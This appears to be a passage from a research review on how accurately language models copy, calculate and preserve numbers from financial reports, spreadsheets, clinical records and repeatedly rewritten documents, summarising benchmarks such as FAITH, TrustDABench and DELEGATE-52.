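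In a pilot with nine companies, financial experts examined 1,124 numbers and judged that 300 could be restored from the tables and text. Of these, 212 needed only direct lookup. The main test covered 453 companies and 2,406 numbers. A value counted as correct if it matched after allowing for rounding and equivalent scales, such as $1,230 million and $1.23 billion. The unit, such as a dollar or percent sign, had a separate score. Results for seven of the models in the main test were:

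| Model | Direct lookup | Comparative | Bivariate | Multivariate | Value | Unit | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80.0% | 95.8% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 97.8% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30.0% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.8% | 72.3% | 53.3% | 10.0% | 71.9% | 92.1% | 70.0% |
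| Mistral Small 24B | 45.3% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 0.0% | 64.2% | 53.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 10.0% | 40.9% | 42.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 37.7% | 15.2% |

At least one of Claude's figures must be a misprint, because its results for the four kinds of reasoning imply an overall score of about 92%, not the 95.6% given. The other rows add up. Each score in the multivariate column is based on only ten numbers, so a single answer changes it by ten points.

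Gemini gave the right value 97.8% of the time, more often than Claude, but lost several points overall because it more often got the unit wrong.

Zhang and colleagues kept a number in the main test only if three of the tested models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all judged that it could be restored. In the pilot, this rule would have dropped 24 of the 300 numbers that the experts considered answerable, probably some of the harder ones, and kept 11 that they considered unanswerable. The rule could favour these three models, but the advantage looks small, since they also scored between 89.7% and 95% on the numbers that people had chosen.

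Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning becomes more complex. The pilot supports this, because all 16 models did better at direct lookup than at either comparative or bivariate calculation. In the main test, however, eight of the 16 did worse at direct lookup than at bivariate calculation. People labelled the kinds of reasoning in the pilot, but in the main test the models that answered correctly provided the labels.

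Missing units may explain part of the reversal. Six of those eight models gave the right unit less than 60% of the time, while the other eight all gave it at least 60% of the time. A dollar figure from a table often needs a unit and scale from outside its cell. But dividing one measure by another often produces a percentage, and the prompt told models when to give one.

The most striking scale errors came from Llama 3.3 70B, which often wrote figures such as "$150" for "$150 million". According to Zhang and colleagues, correcting these errors alone would raise its accuracy from 37% to 57.7%. The paper's text describes these figures as value accuracy, but its table lists 37% as the overall score and 40.9% as value accuracy. Scale errors account for about 28% to 33% of the model's failures, depending on which starting figure is right.

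Failure to read captions may explain only part of this. The same model gave the right unit 95.3% of the time in the pilot but 42.5% in the main test, and Mistral Small's score fell from 97.7% to 53.4%. Such large drops on similar documents suggest that the answer format also changed.

One example shows how much reasoning a single number can require. A report stated that a fund had paid $20.2 million for a 90% interest in a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. With the $20.2 million hidden, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. They had overlooked the mortgage. A table gave the owner's 18.1% share of that debt as $7.2 million, so Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the full debt, subtracted it from the price and took 90% of the rest:

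$$\left(62.1 - \frac{7.2}{0.181}\right) \times 0.9 \approx 20.1$$

Gemini used the right method and answered $20.2 million, which matches the report. However, it made a small rounding error, cutting the debt from $39.78 million to $39.7 million. Without that error, its answer would have been $20.1 million.

FAITH estimates how often models fail at plain lookup in long documents. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 3% of the time, and the next two models failed 8% to 9% of the time. FAITH hid only numbers, so it can't show whether words would have been easier to restore. Hiding words such as "rose" and "fell" in the same reports would allow that comparison.

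### Statements about the whole table

A model can also misreport a table without writing a wrong digit. "Most people over 70 are retired" is a numerical claim that no single cell can confirm, so the model has to select the people over 70, count how many are retired and check that they make up more than half.

Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested claims of this kind. They had four open models write 20 statements about each of 100 artificial tables, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". Each table had 15 rows and between 5 and 10 columns. Each model then wrote a short program to check its own statements against the table. People also checked the statements for 30 tables per model:

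| Model | Statements true according to the program | Statements true according to people | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

In most disagreements, the program rejected a true statement. For example, some programs treated "most" as "all" and counted any exception as an error.

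Across all the tables, at least 96% of every model's statements referred only to things in the table. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 100%, yet fewer than half of its statements passed the check. Searching for names or values that weren't in the table would therefore have missed nearly all of its errors. The tables were also far smaller than those in an annual report, so length alone can't explain the weaker models' errors.

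### Spreadsheets and missing entries

Newer systems often use programs to read spreadsheets, so they don't have to flatten the whole table into a prompt. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that could write and run code. They started from questions with known answers and altered the files in 19 ways to produce 2,340 new tasks. Twelve of the alterations left the right answer unchanged, and seven made the question impossible to answer.

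The harmless alterations included shuffling rows, renaming headers, splitting a table into linked parts and converting figures to another unit along with their labels. Shi and colleagues counted how often a model failed after such a change on a question it had answered correctly before. For the impossible questions, a model scored 1 for declining to answer and giving the right reason, 0.5 for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and 0 for any other response. Averages over two sets of questions for five of the models were:

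| Model | Failures after a harmless change | Score on impossible questions (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.1% | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.7% | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2% | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.0% | 7.5 |

Shuffling rows or columns and renaming headers did relatively little damage. Adding rows clearly marked as not part of the data caused every model the most trouble. A program that adds up the whole column will include such a row unless the model excludes it. For seven of the eight models, the next most harmful change was moving records between the sheets of a workbook. Access to code seems to reduce problems with order and position, but the model still has to select which cells to include.

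The results on impossible questions are more relevant to silent alterations. Models averaged 16.5 out of 100 at noticing missing information and 0.5 at noticing contradictions. One kind of contradiction gave the same fact two values, and another gave two columns the same header. If the invented firm's table had two columns headed "2024", one with revenue of 1,348.2 and the other with 1,384.2, a model would probably report one of the figures without mentioning the conflict.

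Requests from real workplaces add another difficulty because the answer is often a list. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collects 70 requests from professionals, each with a complete workbook or data file. The files have 2.18 million filled cells in total. Experts wrote roughly 11 criteria for each answer, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. In more than half of the tasks, the criteria required a complete list with no extra items.

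The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%. Scores this low are possible even if most numbers in the answers were right. If a model met each criterion independently 92% of the time, it would pass only about 40% of tasks with 11 criteria. The professionals also built the tasks around work where AI models had already failed them, and many criteria don't involve numbers.

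Garre and colleagues examined four failed attempts in detail. In one, a property company needed a table of tenancies with expiring discounts or usable break clauses. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine tenancies that qualified, all correctly. The other three were on a separate sheet of break clauses, where a filter hid one of them. In another attempt, GPT 6 Astra had to find the codes that a set of medical forms used for housebound patients. It gave three codes with the right values and left out five.

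Because the researchers chose these attempts as examples, they don't show how common such omissions are. They do show that measuring numerical fidelity can miss omissions. Every entry in both answers matched its source, so a person checking each one against the file would have found nothing wrong. But a total rent based on the six tenancies would be too low, and a patient count based on the three codes could miss many patients.

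## Do calculators and code solve the problem?

A summary often needs numbers that aren't in the source. If the invented firm's table had no column for the change, a model reporting the growth in revenue would have to calculate it from the two revenue figures. It could do this internally, work it out in writing, or use a program. The program is by far the most reliable at arithmetic, but the model still has to give it the right numbers and report the answer correctly.

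### How a model does arithmetic internally

A pocket calculator adds any two numbers by the same fixed procedure, while language models learn a less tidy method from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. Roughly, the distance along the spring corresponds to the number's size, and the angle around it to a repeating feature, such as the last digit.

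The models appear to add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, because adding hours on a clock face works the same way. On a circle like the ones Levy and Geva found for digits, each number is 36° further round than the one before, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 7 + 5, the angles are 252° and 180°, which add up to 432°, or one full turn plus 72°. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12.

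*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that such wave-like features are only part of the explanation, and that models combine many rules of thumb, none of which works for every sum. In an invented example, one rule might favour even answers and another answers between 150 and 180. The model then gives the answer with the most support.

A model that works like this should often be nearly right, and there is some evidence of that. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems with factors of up to four digits, and had them answer without any working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. If a model made an error of that size when converting $1,348.2 million to euros at a rate of 0.92, it might give €1,254 million instead of €1,240.3 million, and few readers would notice.

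When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (even or odd) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This would happen if the model tracked parity separately from the digit itself. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one, as they would be after a missed carry. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it isn't a general feature of how models multiply.

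Longer numbers are harder, especially to multiply. Adding two numbers of $n$ digits takes about $n$ column sums, while long multiplication takes $n^2$ products of single digits, or 64 for two eight-digit numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and all of them failed at 15. Zeros make multiplication easier. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits predicted accuracy well. By that measure, 4,387 × 2,961 scores 64 and 4,000 × 2,000 scores 16.

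### What the numeracy tests measure

*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which tests models on lists of numbers, share prices, weather records and simple arithmetic. Most questions offer eight answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. GPT-4o scored 41.7% on finding numbers in a list and 11.6% on summarising the list, for example by averaging. DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.2% and 21.8%. Three undergraduates got all of these questions right.

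The 41.7% comes from a test of something harder than copying figures. A typical question asks for the position in the list where −3095 first occurs, so the model has to count entries in a list several thousand tokens long. A model could fail at this and still copy −3095 correctly. Partly because of the cost, Li and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write long working before they answer.

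*Number Cookbook*, by Yang and colleagues, is a cleaner test of calculation. It has 41 kinds of task, from adding fractions to picking out the fifth digit of a number, and the models had to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy at addition fell steeply with length:

| Digits in the longer number | Whole numbers | Decimals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 5–8 | 80% | 60% |
| 9–14 | About 40% | 15% |
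| 15–20 | 15% | Below 5% |

The model got 78% of answers right with five-digit decimals, which are about as long as the firm's revenue figures. That is far too low for a financial summary, although nobody now needs to make a model answer such questions without writing out the steps.

Writing out the steps helps a lot. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow an explicit procedure one step at a time, it added five- and six-digit decimals perfectly. But each answer took about 17 times as long as a direct one, and the steps for seven-digit decimals exceeded the 2,000-token limit.

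Ni reran *Number Cookbook* on newer models. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 correctly answered 92.5% of the questions with shorter numbers and 63.4% of those with longer numbers. A high reasoning setting raised the score on longer numbers to 85.0% but lowered the score on shorter numbers to 86.4%, and it used 21 times as many tokens.

Some of Ni's other scores are hard to believe. On NumericBench questions about lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.9%. On grade-school word problems, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26.4%. Gaps this large may reflect how the models formatted their answers more than their numeracy.

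The most useful of these tests for numerical fidelity comes from medicine, because it separates finding a value from doing something with it. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, took the vital signs of 200 hospital patients and wrote them out as structured records, as sentences from a fixed template, and in the varied style of real clinical notes. They then asked 17 models to do four things:

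- **Find a value**, such as a patient's heart rate at a given time.
- **Calculate**, for example by working out the mean arterial pressure from two blood pressure readings.
- **Compare**, for example by giving the first time that a reading passed a threshold.
- **Count** the records that met a condition.

The models could reason in writing but had no tools. For five of them, accuracy on the structured records and then on the note-style versions was:

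| Model | Find | Calculate | Compare | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% → 98.8% | 97.3% → 93.5% | 86.7% → 72.2% | 78.6% → 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% → 96.3% | 96.7% → 92.5% | 95.3% → 83.0% | 82.6% → 71.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 100% → 87.9% | 97.2% → 94.3% | 94.3% → 77.3% | 76.6% → 63.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 99.6% → 90.4% | 94.7% → 82.7% | 71.3% → 59.6% | 76.6% → 60.2% |
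| MedGemma 4B | 97.5% → 90.8% | 71.3% → 68.8% | 1.6% → 1.8% | 15.9% → 15.4% |

Most models found single values in structured records almost perfectly but made more errors when they had to consider many records at once. Reasoning mode raised Qwen3's comparison score by 23 points but did not improve its counting. Medical training often reduced accuracy. MediPhi got 22% of the structured calculations right, compared with 75.8% for the model it was built from.

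Nguyen and colleagues traced much of the drop on note-style text to abbreviations and missing units, such as "BP 120/70" in place of "blood pressure 120/70 mmHg". The notes also contained errors. When the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, 96% were correct. If each of those was a single record, about a third of ten-record patient histories would contain a faulty one, which could account for some of the wrong counts. The paper also gives a total of 1,624 questions, but its breakdown adds up to 1,424.

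### The last number in the working

A model that writes out its working still has to copy the result into its answer. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested what determines that final number in three small models with about one to two billion parameters. The models worked through 500 grade-school word problems, and Liu kept the correct solutions. Liu then changed some of the numbers in the working, gave it back to the model as if the model had just written it, and added the marker that comes before the final answer, so the model only had to fill in the answer.

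| Working given to the model | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong steps, right result | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right steps, wrong result | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right steps, result removed | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No working | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Gemma's scores are low throughout because it handled the inserted text badly. For Qwen and Llama, the steps made almost no difference as long as the right result was there. When the result was wrong, both models copied it more than 90% of the time. They did better when Liu removed the result, so the wrong number had stopped them from doing arithmetic they could otherwise do. About three quarters of the problems they got right only after the removal needed just one more operation.

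Whether the models copied a number depended on the words around it as well as its position. Liu also added a new wrong number after correct working and varied the words around it. After "the answer is", Qwen copied the number 89% of the time and Llama 88%. With no words around it, the rates fell to 45% and 26%, and after "Note:" they were 21% and 34%. The models tended to copy the last number that was presented as an answer.

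The shortcut is much weaker in larger models. Qwen2.5 7B copied an added wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 4.5% to 31.7% of the time, depending on the number. Liu tested only those two models at that size and no leading models, so we can't assume that a model like GPT-5.5 has the same weakness.

A small model that tends to copy the last number in its working can get a growth rate wrong after calculating it correctly. If the working ends "so the answer is 4.95%, whereas last year the answer was 3.1%", the model may well report 3.1%. With a calculator, the same tendency would usually help, because the tool's result tends to be the last number before the answer.

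### What the calculator guarantees

A tool call moves the arithmetic out of the model. To report the firm's growth this way, a model has to get through four steps:

1. **Choose the inputs.** The model finds the revenue for 2023 and 2024 and decides to divide the difference by the earlier figure.
2. **Write them into code.** It types `(1348.2 - 1284.6) / 1284.6 * 100`.
3. **Run the code.** Software evaluates the expression and returns 4.95096.
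4. **Copy the result into a sentence.** The model writes "Revenue rose 4.95% in 2024."

Here is what can go wrong:

| Step | Error | Sentence in the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the inputs | The model confuses the two years | Revenue fell 4.72% in 2024. |
| Write them into code | It types 1384.2 for 1348.2 | Revenue rose 7.75% in 2024. |
| Run the code | None, apart from negligible rounding | |
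| Copy the result | Two digits change places | Revenue rose 4.59% in 2024. |
| Copy the result | The model attaches it to the wrong item | Profit rose 4.95% in 2024. |

The tool guarantees only that the code runs as written. If the model types a wrong number, such as 1384.2, the software calculates with it and gives no error message. Ni similarly points out that code makes the calculation exact, but the model still has to extract the right quantities, keep their units and set up the equation.

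The probability that the whole sentence is right is a product, in which each term assumes that the earlier steps went well:

$$P(\text{correct}) = p_{\text{choose}} \times p_{\text{write}} \times p_{\text{run}} \times p_{\text{copy}}$$

A calculator raises $p_{\text{run}}$ to almost 1 but doesn't change the other terms. In the FAITH test of annual reports, Claude Sonnet 4 restored 97% of the values that needed only a direct lookup. Calculating growth requires two such values. If lookup errors were independent, both values would be right about 94% of the time, and a calculator could not raise the final accuracy above that.

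### From written programs to built-in calculators

In 2022 and 2023, researchers began having models write programs instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) credits the idea to Chen and colleagues, who called their method program-of-thoughts prompting, and Gao and colleagues, who called theirs program-aided language models. In both methods, the model writes its reasoning as code and a computer runs it. Schick and colleagues then developed Toolformer, a model trained to decide when to call a tool. The model inserted possible calls into its training text, and the researchers kept those that made the text easier to predict.

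Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, put the calculator inside the model instead. They added a module with 17 million parameters after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One part of the module extracts two numbers and an operation from the model's internal state, ordinary code does the calculation, and another part feeds the result back into the tokens that follow. The calculation happens once, when the user's question is complete, without the model writing any code or intermediate steps.

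Training this was awkward, because the corrections that a model learns from can't pass back through a calculator, whose digits are either one thing or another. Dietz and Klakow therefore labelled each training example with the correct numbers and operation, and trained the extracting part on those labels directly. The results on a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, compared with a Llama model that had ordinary extra training on the same data, were:

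| Operation | Ordinary extra training | Built-in calculator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

This removes the chance of mistyping a number into code. It doesn't help with choosing the numbers. The benchmark's questions are all like "What is 324 times 87332?", where there is nothing to choose. Dietz and Klakow say word problems are outside the module's scope, and annual reports are harder still.

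### Which errors remain

Code does remove most arithmetic errors. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) compared a basic system with one that wrote code and had a better way of finding the relevant passages. The questions came from FinQA, a standard set about financial reports. The counts marked "about" follow from the percentages in the paper:

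| Type of error | Basic system | System with code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 208 | 25 |
| Extracting data | About 120 | About 79 |
| Combining several tables | 76 | 77 |
| All errors | About 536 | About 266 |

Arithmetic errors fell by 88%, going from the largest category of error to a minor one. Errors that involved several tables didn't fall. The two systems differed in more than code, so the comparison can't show exactly how much code contributed. But better retrieval is unlikely to have made the sums more accurate.

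*FinanceReasoning* (2025) found a similar reduction by splitting the work between two models. DeepSeek-R1 worked out how to solve each financial problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned that method into a program, ignoring any numbers that DeepSeek-R1 had calculated. This corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors and brought overall accuracy to 87.8%.

The gain was smaller in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), where models had to predict a program's output. Tools fixed 58% of the failures caused by computation errors, and Gemini 2.5's count of these failures fell from 82 to 36.

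How much calculators and code help depends on how many errors are arithmetic. *FinMMDocR* (2025) sorted 100 errors that models made on questions about financial documents. Only five were calculation errors, so a perfect calculator would have fixed at most five. The most common error was misreading the document. Arithmetic accounted for far more of the errors made by the basic system on FinQA, 39%, but that system was also much weaker, and tools have less to fix as models improve at arithmetic.

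Access to code can also introduce errors. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models' solutions to math problems with and without a code interpreter, using GPT-5 as the judge. With code, arithmetic and algebra errors became less common, but faulty logic and unjustified assumptions became more common in nearly all cases, and fewer solutions were free of errors. A model may generalize from a few computed cases instead of proving the result. The equivalent in a summary would be a correctly computed percentage that doesn't answer the reader's question. Tools didn't improve results in DELEGATE-52's repeated editing tasks either.

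### Can the model avoid handling the numbers?

All of this assumes that the model reads a value and types it into the code. A capable agent doesn't have to. If the annual report comes with a data file, the agent can write a program that opens the file and looks the values up:

```
table = read_table("annual_report.csv")
growth = (table["2024"]["Revenue"] / table["2023"]["Revenue"] - 1) * 100
print(f"Revenue rose {growth:.2f}% in 2024.")
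```

The model never types a revenue figure here, so it can't miscopy one. The program also writes the sentence, which is close to insertion by reference. Some mistakes become obvious too, because the program stops with an error if the model specifies a column that doesn't exist. When a model reads the table directly, using the wrong column produces no error.

Calculators and code probably remove most digit errors where they apply. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work that is the closest thing to a direct test. Researchers had models write programs that both selected the data from a table and did the arithmetic, and accuracy on financial questions rose from below 30% to nearly 80%. However, they had also restructured the tables and added subject-specific rules, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from not having the model handle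 the values itself.

The program still depends on the model to choose the right labels. If the file has two rows called "Revenue", one for the whole firm and one for a subsidiary, the code may calculate an exact figure from the wrong one. The models tested in TrustDABench had similar trouble with rows marked as not part of the data, even though they could run code. The program above also always prints the word "rose", so it would report a fall in revenue as "Revenue rose -4.72%".

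Many documents also have no data file. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (2026) deals with scanned financial reports, where a model has to extract the values from noisy text before code can do the calculation. Similarly, a program can search for a figure in the middle of a paragraph, but the model usually has to read the paragraph first to know which figure to search for.

It also matters whether models use code at all. *From Proof to Program* found that reasoning models, including GPT-5, ran code on about 50% more problems than models without reasoning. But those were mathematical problems, where calculation is the obvious step. An agent summarising a report may not run code just to repeat a number from it.

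None of these studies counted how many values the models retyped and how many they had a program read from the source. An agent's saved code would make this easy to check. If a number appears in both the code and the source document, the model probably retyped it, whereas code that looks up a value contains only labels. Comparing the error rates of the two kinds of program on the same files would show how much it helps to have the program read values directly.

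## What happens to numbers when a document is rewritten many times?

Office documents often pass through a model more than once. For example, one person has a model shorten a report, another has it translate the shorter version, and a third has it reorder a table. The model usually receives only the latest version, so a number that changed in an earlier pass is now part of its source.

Suppose a model rewrites the invented firm's report and turns revenue of $1,348.2 million into $1,384.2 million. In the next pass, even a perfectly faithful model will copy the wrong figure. Only a second error that exactly reversed the first would restore the right one. A reader might still suspect the error from the unchanged growth figure of 4.95%, but only until the model recalculates it in a later pass.

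A number can go wrong even when every rewrite is faithful to the version before it. One rewrite rounds $1,348.2 million to $1.35 billion, and the next rounds $1.35 billion to $1.4 billion. Both follow the usual rounding rule, but the original figure rounds to $1.3 billion. Anyone who compared each version only with the previous one would miss this error.

### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested how errors build up when models translate a text repeatedly. A model translated an English text into another language and back, then repeated the process on the result, for 100 rounds. The texts were 450 extracts of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the study used six intermediate languages.

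FActScore, the measure of factuality used here, breaks the rewritten text into small claims and has another model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) check each one against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports. It covers only claims that are still in the text, so a model isn't penalized for dropping a number.

Factuality fell in every language, but four to five times as fast through Thai as through French when Llama translated news articles. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. In the most complex chain, two models took turns and each round passed through four languages. Nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds, with the score at 0.054 after ten and 0.04 after 100.

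One of their examples follows a news story that Llama translated through Thai:

| Round | Event | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Slabs fall off a lorry and write off a passing car | £50,000, the car's value |
| 2 | A slab falls off a lorry and damages a passing car | Up to £50,000, the car's value |
| 10 | A rock falls off a bus | $50,000, the fine for the bus |
| 50 | A rock hits a bus and causes an explosion | $50,000, compensation for the bus |
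| 100 | A rock hits a small car and causes an explosion | $50,000, compensation for the car |

The digits "50,000" appeared in every version of the story, though almost everything else changed. By the tenth round, the number was no longer faithful to the original because its currency and the thing it described had both changed. A search for the digits alone would miss this error. Mohamed and colleagues chose this example to illustrate distortion, so it can't show how often digits survive.

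Temperature made a large difference. When 30 news articles were repeatedly translated into French and back at a temperature near zero, factuality fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. A likely reason is that translation at a very low temperature is nearly deterministic, so once a text translates back to itself, it will keep doing so. This prevents new errors, but any wrong number already in the text remains.

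Mohamed and colleagues also found that text remained more factual as the prompt became stricter. They compared a bare request to translate; their standard prompt, which asked the model to preserve all the meaning; and a longer prompt that also forbade it to add, omit or modify any detail. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found something similar in chains of 50 rewrites. Texts converged more strongly on a common end state when models continued them or took inspiration from them than when models rephrased them. They tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, but not numbers.

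Neither experiment provides much evidence about leading models. The translation study used only models with seven to nine billion parameters. Its score also combines claims of every kind, so the score doesn't show whether numbers were preserved longer than words.

### Twenty edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested much stronger models on more realistic work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, was introduced in April 2026 and contains 310 real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

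Each editing task is paired with another that reverses it. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In the next session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the output can be compared with the original and nobody has to write a reference answer for either step. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. The prompt also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the model doesn't need.

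Rounding can prevent an edit to numbers from being reversed exactly. Another task converts the same accounts to euros. At an illustrative rate of 0.92 euros to the dollar, $10.06 becomes €9.26 after rounding, which converts back to $10.07. Laban and colleagues required edits to be fully reversible and often had the model keep a separate file of any information an edit would otherwise destroy.

After $k$ interactions, the score compares the original document $s$ with the reconstruction $\hat{s}$ after $k/2$ round trips:

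$$\text{RS@}k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

Each domain has its own software for comparing versions. The recipe software extracts ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. General measures of similarity were poor substitutes. Even GPT-5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in scores when the two versions had similar lengths.

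Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. Scores out of 100 for six of them were:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the top three models lost about 25%, and all 19 models together lost about half. A short test would have been misleading, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten.

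The scores fell more slowly than they would have if the models had lost the same proportion in every round trip as in the first. At that rate, GPT-5.4 would have finished at about 56. One reason is that most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so the models repeated some of them. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated a single task and at 66.9 when the tasks varied, so new kinds of edit seem to do more damage than repeated ones.

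A model can score well even if some of its edits were wrong. If it converted the accounts from dollars to euros at the wrong rate and recorded that rate in the file, a later session could use it to restore the dollar amounts perfectly, even though every euro amount had been wrong. A model could also score well by doing nothing, but a check of 12,409 steps found that models at least partly attempted the task in 93.8% of them.

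### Large failures and quiet ones

Scores fell more on longer documents. Laban and colleagues cut five documents, including accounts and a spreadsheet, to sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on the shortest versions and 59.9 on the longest. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. There were only five documents at each size, but the trend is clear, and an annual report is far longer than any of them.

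Removing the unneeded documents raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. In a longer run of 100 interactions, its score fell below 60 and was still falling at the end.

Most individual runs lacked the gradual decay that the averages suggest. A model would restore a document almost perfectly several times and then lose ten points or more in one round trip. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of total loss to these critical failures. For individual models, the share ranged from 81% to 97%. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one critical failure.

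This makes the scores a poor way to detect isolated wrong numbers. In a list of 100 payments, one wrong amount would probably lower the score by a point or less, so it would never count as a critical failure. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. A model could meet that standard and still get a payment wrong, which might matter a great deal to the recipient.

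They also separated deletion from corruption by counting items, such as ingredients or payments, before and after. If $c$ is the share of the original number of items still present (at most 1) and $s$ is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{deletion} = 1 - c \qquad \text{corruption} = c - s$$

For example, if a document starts with 100 payments and ends with 95, and its score is 0.80, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 loss and corruption for 0.15. The method counts items without matching them, so if a model drops one payment and invents another, the error counts as corruption rather than deletion.

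Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models lose less overall, but a larger share of their loss is hard to notice. A file with the right number of payments but some wrong amounts looks normal, while one that has shrunk by a third is visibly wrong. Loss from causes other than deletion is the benchmark's closest measure of silent alterations, although it also includes wrong words and broken formatting.

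### Did numbers do worse than prose?

DELEGATE-52 does not score numbers against prose. Its software checks both and combines them into one score per document. The appendices contain some indirect evidence, all of it from single round trips by GPT-5.2. Averages for the five groups of domains were:

| Group | Score | Words containing a digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and engineering | 97.3 | 17% |
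| Code and configuration | 95.6 | 8% |
| Creative and media | 94.4 | 13% |
| Structured records | 91.5 | 13% |
| Everyday | 89.9 | 10% |

Among individual documents, those with more digits did slightly better, by 0.16 standard deviations. Documents with repetitive phrasing did better by 0.26, and those that read more like ordinary prose did worse by the same amount. These results are weak evidence against the idea that numbers are especially fragile, because digits tend to occur in files with a regular layout, and the layout may explain the better results. Code has the fewest digits of any group and the second-highest score.

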